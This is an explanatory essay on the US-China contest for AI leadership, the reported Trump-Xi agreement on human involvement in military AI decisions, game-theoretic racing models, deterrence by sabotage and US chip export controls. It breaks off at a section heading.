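# The US-China contest for AI supremacy and whether joint statements on human control can constrain it

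## The two rivals, their statements and the terms used

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he insisted that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between the two positions, saying that competition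 had nothing to do with a rule that no major military operation starts without a human being.

Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Whether the two halves of Bessent's interview are consistent depends on what the competition is about and how far a promise of this kind can be relied on.

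### What "AI supremacy" can mean

The Trump administration describes AI competition as a single race with a single winner. On its website, under the title *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, it writes that the United States is competing for "global dominance", and that whoever has the largest "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and security benefits. But the country with the best models need not also have the most computing power, the widest use of AI in its economy or the greatest military advantage from it.

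The best models are the easiest to compare because researchers can run the same tests on all of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, drafting a contract and explaining a blood test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its figures, which run to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine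 months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Chinese accounts can sound very different. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the American figures. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154, and Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released two months earlier, scored about 145, a difference of less than 6 percent. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, so Qwen3-Max did not quite match an American model that was five months older. Epoch also set its scale by convention, fixing one older model at 130 and another at 150, so percentage differences in the scores don't mean much. The gap is probably better measured in months, though that measure also depends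 on the choice of tests.

China's position is stronger among models that anyone can download. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so that others can run the models themselves. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, it found the model weaker than the leading American ones, but it also found a growing number of Chinese companies at the world frontier of open-weight models. Epoch AI (2026) found that this frontier has lagged the closed one by an average of only four months since January 2026. China's position is also more secure because it has many strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese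 developers.

A country can also lead in compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights through an enormous number of calculations, and developers have found that more calculations, with more data and a larger model, tend to give a more capable result. A trained model needs further calculations for every answer, so a country's stock of chips limits how many people and companies it can serve, as well as how many experiments its researchers can run. Chips are physical goods that only a few companies make, so governments restrict their sale first when they want to hold a rival back. They can do this with export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of a good or service to foreign buyers or require a license for it.

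More compute does not reliably produce better models, however. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used roughly 80 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi, which appeared almost nine months later, still scored higher, at 145 against 139. A developer that comes second can use methods that others have already worked out. Bessent called China's home-grown chip industry "probably many years behind", and said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. He was defending his government's chip policy at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, China's models have stayed within months of America's even though its chips are years behind.

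Use of AI in the economy is harder to measure. The broadcaster DW (2026) reports that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing the frontier, while Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have concentrated on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. For a factory that wants to spot faulty parts, a cheap model running on its own machines may well be worth more than the strongest model at a higher price. A country could therefore trail at the frontier and still get more out of AI, or the reverse, and the test scores above would not measure this.

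Military advantage is the least visible of the four. An armed force needs capable software, sensors, its own data, connections between the software and the weapons, and officers who know when to distrust the output. Experience also matters, and Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, reports that US forces used AI more extensively in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier war. No public test compares the two countries' military systems as Epoch compares their commercial models, so each side has to guess and may guess too high.

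### Two slippery words: "frontier" and "super intelligence"

Which models count as "frontier" changes as AI improves. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in March 2023, scored about 126 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored about 140. Any promise about frontier models therefore needs a definition that someone keeps up to date.

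US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark under the scheme, and the National Security Agency will then use it to decide which models count as frontier models. A secret test may suit a scheme between a government and its own companies, but it would be of little use in an agreement with China, whose officials could not tell which models the agreement covered.

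"Super intelligence" is a confusing term because it has two meanings. Superintelligence, written as one word, ordinarily means AI that would surpass the best human minds in virtually every field. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That legal definition covers roughly any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, so a spam filter counts as SI.

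The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Usage has stayed mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to the high standard the term implies.

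This matters for Shenzhen because Bessent used the new term when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions "that SI makes". As a member of Trump's cabinet, he probably meant SI in the administration's sense, in which case the promise would cover software that armies already use. A reader who takes SI in the ordinary sense would think the promise was about machines that do not exist yet.

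### The ladder of commitments

Governments can commit themselves in many ways, and news reports tend to call all of them agreements. These commitments can be ranked roughly by how much a government puts at stake.

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | One government announces what it will or will not do | In 1964, after its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons |
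| Readout | One government's own published account of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved | After Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, each government issued its own account |
| Joint statement | A text whose wording both governments have accepted | At Geneva in 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one |
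| Political commitment | A promise between governments that creates no duty under international law | In 2024 China and the United States reached an understanding that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| Treaty | A written agreement that binds its parties under international law | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections |
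| Treaty with inspections | A binding agreement that also lets each party check on the other | Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases |

The first two forms need only one government. In a joint statement, both governments accept the wording, so neither can later claim to have been misquoted. The third and fourth rows overlap because a joint statement is a kind of document and a political commitment is a kind of promise. One joint statement may contain several political commitments or none, and two governments can also make a political commitment without a joint text. A government that breaks a treaty breaks the law as well as a promise, but its partners may never find out without verification, the means by which one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Satellites and spies provide some verification without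 the other government's consent. Inspections provide more, but they require a government to let a rival's officials into places it would rather keep closed.

The 2024 understanding is the closest precedent for what Bessent described. Wang reported before Trump's visit to China earlier in 2026 that the two sides might go on to discuss that understanding in more detail. Bessent's remark carries less weight than a formal readout because it was one official's spoken account, on television, of what two presidents had agreed.

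### Where the human stands

Four terms recur in any discussion of military AI.

A system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot act until a person approves the action. An operator who must authorise each missile launch is in the loop.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, fire at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could give the order, but the crew can still switch the guns off.

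A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and suggests targets or actions for people to decide on. The American company Palantir makes one called the Maven Smart System. Wang writes that US forces used it in the war with Iran to collect and analyse data from many sources and to recommend possible operations.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, an early example, is a drone that circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar.

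Bessent's word "involved" does not make clear which of these arrangements the two presidents had in mind. A person on the loop is involved in some sense, and so is an officer who approves a list of targets that software has drawn up, however little time the officer has to review it. Bessent also referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second covers far less than the first.

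### Two separate questions

One question is whether statements can keep humans in military decisions. Such a promise covers how armed forces use the systems they have, so a government could keep it fully while its companies trained stronger models every few months. The other question is whether statements can slow the competition in capabilities, meaning what the models can do. According to Bessent, the presidents did not promise in Shenzhen to slow that competition, and he argued for keeping the American lead.

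The second question also needs different evidence. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap matters less than the gap if American companies slowed down. They distinguish domestic sources of Chinese capability (compute, talent and data) from American ones (smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another). If most of China's progress comes from American sources, a slower American frontier would slow China too, and the United States would give up fairly little by holding back. If most of it comes from domestic sources, China could catch up during a pause, and Washington would want far more than a statement before agreeing to pause.

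## Why each country fears falling behind

A government that wants to avoid an arms race can still join one because it cannot be sure what its rival will do. Political scientists developed this explanation with battleships and hydrogen bombs in mind. How well it applies to AI depends largely on what leaders in Washington and Beijing think the winner would gain.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the problem arises because no authority above states can enforce their agreements. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid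 any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

Misunderstanding makes this worse. Leaders who are sure of their own good intentions tend to assume the rival is sure of them too, and take its objections as proof of bad faith. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Bessent's defence of the American lead after Shenzhen may reflect the same mistake. He sees the lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models, while an official in Beijing may see a rival that wants to stay strong enough to dictate terms.

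Jervis thought that states could largely escape the dilemma when they could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending was easier than attacking. The first condition is hard to meet with AI. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for a hacker, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing. Analysts disagree about the second condition, as the argument over decisive leads below shows.

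### Hold back or race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the problem more exact. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to hold back in AI or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are only illustrative.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does.

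| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a state gains the most from racing when it is certain its rival will hold back.

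Jervis took his other game, the stag hunt, from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Every hunter in a group would rather have a stag than a rabbit, but they can trap the stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

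Joint restraint is now the best outcome for both states, better than winning alone. But each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, because it yields 4 if the other side does the same and 0 otherwise. Racing yields 3 if the other side holds back and 2 if it races, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60 percent will race, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

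According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited, meaning how much a state would lose by holding back alone, drives the dilemma more than anything else. If the payoff for holding back alone is −4 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 2/3 to 6/7. If the payoff is 1, because the state could catch up later, it needs only 1/2. American officials debated the danger of holding back alone in the early years of the Cold War, when they were deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could let the Soviet Union gain a lead and still be safe, while supporters predicted near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first.

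Repetition can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the game goes on indefinitely, a state that defects gets 5 once and then, when its rival retaliates, 1 in every later round instead of 3. With these numbers, a state has no incentive to defect if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This reasoning requires a next round, which a state has no reason to count on if it expects one side to win for good.

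### A model of cutting corners

The tables leave out the possibility that the winner's own AI might go wrong, a danger peculiar to this technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger in a race to build the first very powerful AI. The competing "teams" can stand for companies or countries.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that serves it best given the others'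 choices.

The maximum *μ* sets how much skill counts relative to recklessness. A team can get far ahead by dropping precautions if *μ* is low, but gains very little from doing so if it is high.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

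Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing more about capabilities generally increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. It can therefore take every precaution when far ahead but takes almost none when a rival is close behind. By this logic, regular news that China is only months behind could make American developers less careful.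 However, when enmity is low and taking risks greatly improves a team's chances of winning, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams also sometimes lowers the risk.

The model also doesn't allow teams to make promises or check on each other, so it does not follow that rivals should hide their safety measures from one another. Sharing them might well help, even in cases where disclosing capabilities hurts.

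Later models qualify other parts of it. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, assumed that entry is costly and found that only the strongest teams would then compete, so the number of contestants is unlikely ever to be large. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that if supremacy is close, those who ignore safety win at society's expense, but if it is far off, under some conditions more risk-taking leaves everyone better off and blanket regulation does harm. To apply these models, a government would need to know how close supremacy is and how much winning is worth, and experts disagree on both.

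### Why a small lead can look decisive

Being a few months behind in most technologies is a commercial nuisance, but AI may differ because it can help to improve itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over part of the work of designing the next generation, which is then better at designing the one after it. The same may happen with chips and the factories that make them. Many expect this loop to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and to superintelligence soon afterwards. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI.

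A short lead in AI could become a large military advantage if technological progress speeds up. Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century of progress within a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of seven months, about the average American lead on Epoch AI's index, would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress. The country behind would reach the same point seven months later, but the leader might already have used its advantage. Some analysts fear that the leader could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving a nuclear power without a deterrent.

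Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which faster-thinking machines would not necessarily speed up. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to pass any advantage to the rival. According to an article in Lawfare, AI knowledge also leaks so readily through copying and reverse engineering that racing ahead often speeds up the competitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely.

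Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a broader objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a study of which countries came out ahead in earlier industrial revolutions. He found that inventing a technology first, or dominating the new industry that made it, mattered less than spreading it through the whole economy. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other powers by using its large supply of ordinary engineers to spread machine tools from one industry to another. Japan excelled in electronics in the 1980s but did not displace the United States, where computers spread more widely. On this view, the contest over AI will take decades, and a seven-month gap at the frontier will not decide it.

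Ding has doubted that his theory favours China, despite the country's factories and cheap open models. He argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His evidence comes from machines such as electric motors, which could not design better versions of themselves. If AI research does accelerate itself, that history may be a poor guide.

This dispute affects which of the two tables fits. If a small lead is decisive, racing alone is worth a great deal and holding back alone is ruinous, which points towards the prisoner's dilemma. If use across the economy matters more, a country that falls a few months behind loses little and can wait. The risk of losing control also changes the payoffs. Someone who thinks a hurried winner would probably build something it could not control will place little value on winning, and will see the contest as a stag hunt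 at worst.

### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration described a race for "global dominance" in the first line of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It also wrote there that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. The plan's measures include fewer regulatory barriers, faster data centre construction, pressure on US states not to pass their own AI rules, and more government purchases of AI, above all by the Defense Department.

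Trump was even more direct in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails ahead of Xi summit* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported, however, that Xi spoke that day of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Five days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report, also quotes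 House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that heavy regulation would "lose the race to China". American voters seem less worried about losing that race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

The Trump administration's definition of winning is less clear than its slogans. Under Joe Biden, senior officials feared that China might reach AGI first and gain a permanent advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026. Several of Trump's advisers have rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy there until March 2026, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, the two countries are competing for customers,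 and the loser would suffer a setback it could survive.

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to bring AI into one industry after another, as the 2015 Internet Plus policy did with the internet. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the policy. China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government does want to lead, and in 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

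Beijing complains that Washington wants to hold China down. Chinese officials have criticised US export controls on chips as a constraint on their companies. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, describes an American debate that runs between keeping US dominance and "preventing China from catching up". The scholars are not government spokesmen, but their account of the chip trade comes close to illustrating Jervis's security dilemma. As a safeguard, the United States requires chips bound for China to pass through its territory for testing. In China this raises fears of tampering and hidden back doors, and strengthens the case for home-made chips. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, meanwhile, said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

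### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the US and China are both racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. He thinks the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and remains one in important respects, and he notes that its promoters are nearly all in the West and often profit from it. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They saw no sign of a Chinese crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, whereas an American commission had recommended such a programme to Congress in 2024.

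Funding and the use of computing power in China suggest that Beijing is not racing to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it. To do so, it would have to gather its scarce computing power in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt at this. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body and contact with the physical world.

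This evidence is good, but there is less of it than it seems. The writer of the Transformer article is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, so the two accounts are not independent. A secret programme would not appear in published plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promised to "explore development paths" for it, a cautious phrase but a new one. China's restraint may also be partly due to its shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting on ever more computing power would currently make little sense for Chinese laboratories. That could change if they had the chips, or if events convinced Beijing that the Americans were right about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues were therefore probably wise to include the word "yet" when they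 wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are running it against each other. Their view is supported by the fact that Chinese models lag behind American ones, so an American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends entirely on the distance to the runner-up, so most of the pressure to cut corners would come from within the United States. The US and Chinese governments could then agree on a great deal without reducing that pressure.

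The companies have nevertheless invoked China to advance their interests. Transformer reports that organisers of a campaign against a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". It also describes a submission to the White House in which OpenAI cites China in support of every policy proposal. In 2017, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Much of this evidence concerns lobbying, and the threat may be partly real even if lobbyists exaggerate it.

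A false claim that two countries are racing can cause them to race. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant remarked that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In the stag hunt, such an announcement lowers the rival's estimate of *p*. Once the estimate drops below 2/3, the rival races too, and those who predicted this will feel vindicated.

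### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the fear of falling behind could also restrain both countries. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, the other side has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is based on this argument. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. Weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

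Hendrycks and his co-authors call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state bids for AI dominance, it may succeed and dominate its rival, or it may lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The rival will therefore prefer sabotage to waiting. It can start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate as far as bombing the data centres. Because each side can foresee this, neither should make the bid. They believed that the major powers were already in roughly this position, and proposed to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities.

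The threat of sabotage reduces the reward for racing alone in the first table. If that reward fell from 5 to 2 and the other numbers stayed the same, joint restraint would become the best outcome for each side, and a state would hold back if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* includes "carefully crafted deterrence measures" among its alternatives to racing, though it qualifies them with "perhaps".

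But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several places. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while nothing clearly marks the point when a training run goes from ordinary progress to a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, particularly if the last stage of development went quickly and depended more on better software than on new buildings.

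The effects of sabotage are also uncertain. Spoiling a training run delays the victim by some months, after which it can start again with better security or spread the work over more sites. Bombing would do more damage, but it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and a threat to do that over a computer program might not be credible. Covert attacks are also risky because a country that doesn't know an enemy has compromised its systems may go into a crisis overconfident, so that both sides expect to win.

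Not everyone thinks speed makes such a crisis more likely. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. The title suggests that racing could bring clarity, which deterrence by sabotage badly needs because each side would have to know fairly accurately how far the other had progressed.

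Deterrence of this kind also depends on governments believing that AI could give one country a decisive lead. If Chinese leaders see AI as something like electricity, they have little reason to risk a war over an American data centre, and an American president who knew this would not feel deterred. If they came to share Washington's more alarming theories, the threat would become credible, but there would also be a real danger of one side acting on it too early.

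## How the two countries compete in chips, models and money

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the rule and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026). Bessent, who presented the agreement on human control as a major achievement, heads the Treasury.

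### How a chip control works

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed for a different number length. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area.

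The seller must get the licence, as must anyone who sends the chip on from one foreign country to another or passes it to someone else in the same country. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips.

The November rule also makes sellers responsible for a data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the test. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. At 15,800 TPP each, the limit equals about 760 H100s, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives about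 750, or 330 of the newer B200. The limit is low, since developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid it, because BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that share workloads. Those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers find out about their buyers. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't just avoid asking. BIS publishes warning signs and keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. But a false address or a chain of middlemen can deceive an honest seller. The new rule therefore also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion,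 unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US stops sales to China of chips that exceed limits on both performance and the speed of their links to other chips | Nvidia sells versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test of link speed and widens the test of performance | Nvidia designs a weaker chip for China, the H20 |
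| December 2024 | BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List | China bans exports of three metals used in electronics to the US |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration sets up worldwide licensing of AI chips and controls some model weights | The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule |
| December 2025 | Trump allows licensed sales of the H200 to China | Beijing holds up the purchases |
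| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally scraps most of the January 2025 rule | Asian data centres look for American customers |

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the 2022 export controls a landmark in US-China relations. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* found that the 2023 and 2024 updates served the same aims. The technical tests changed because buyers kept getting around them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials had underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. They had also relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor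 export restrictions* records that BIS removed that test in 2023.

Others went through intermediaries. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions an accusation that the Chinese company SenseTime bought banned components this way, and describes how another, iFlyTek, rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips from third parties. Renting had the advantage that no chip had to cross the Chinese border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance". BIS had clear authority over exporting a chip but much less over using one through the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to fill that gap, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes. The November rule addresses the same problem through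 the sale of the chip. According to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), it was also Washington's first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

Rented chips had become important by then. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, the model Moonshot announced in July 2026. The market reacted quickly to the new rule, and by late November the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 percent from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which also reported the price fall.

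### Why China ordered so few H200s

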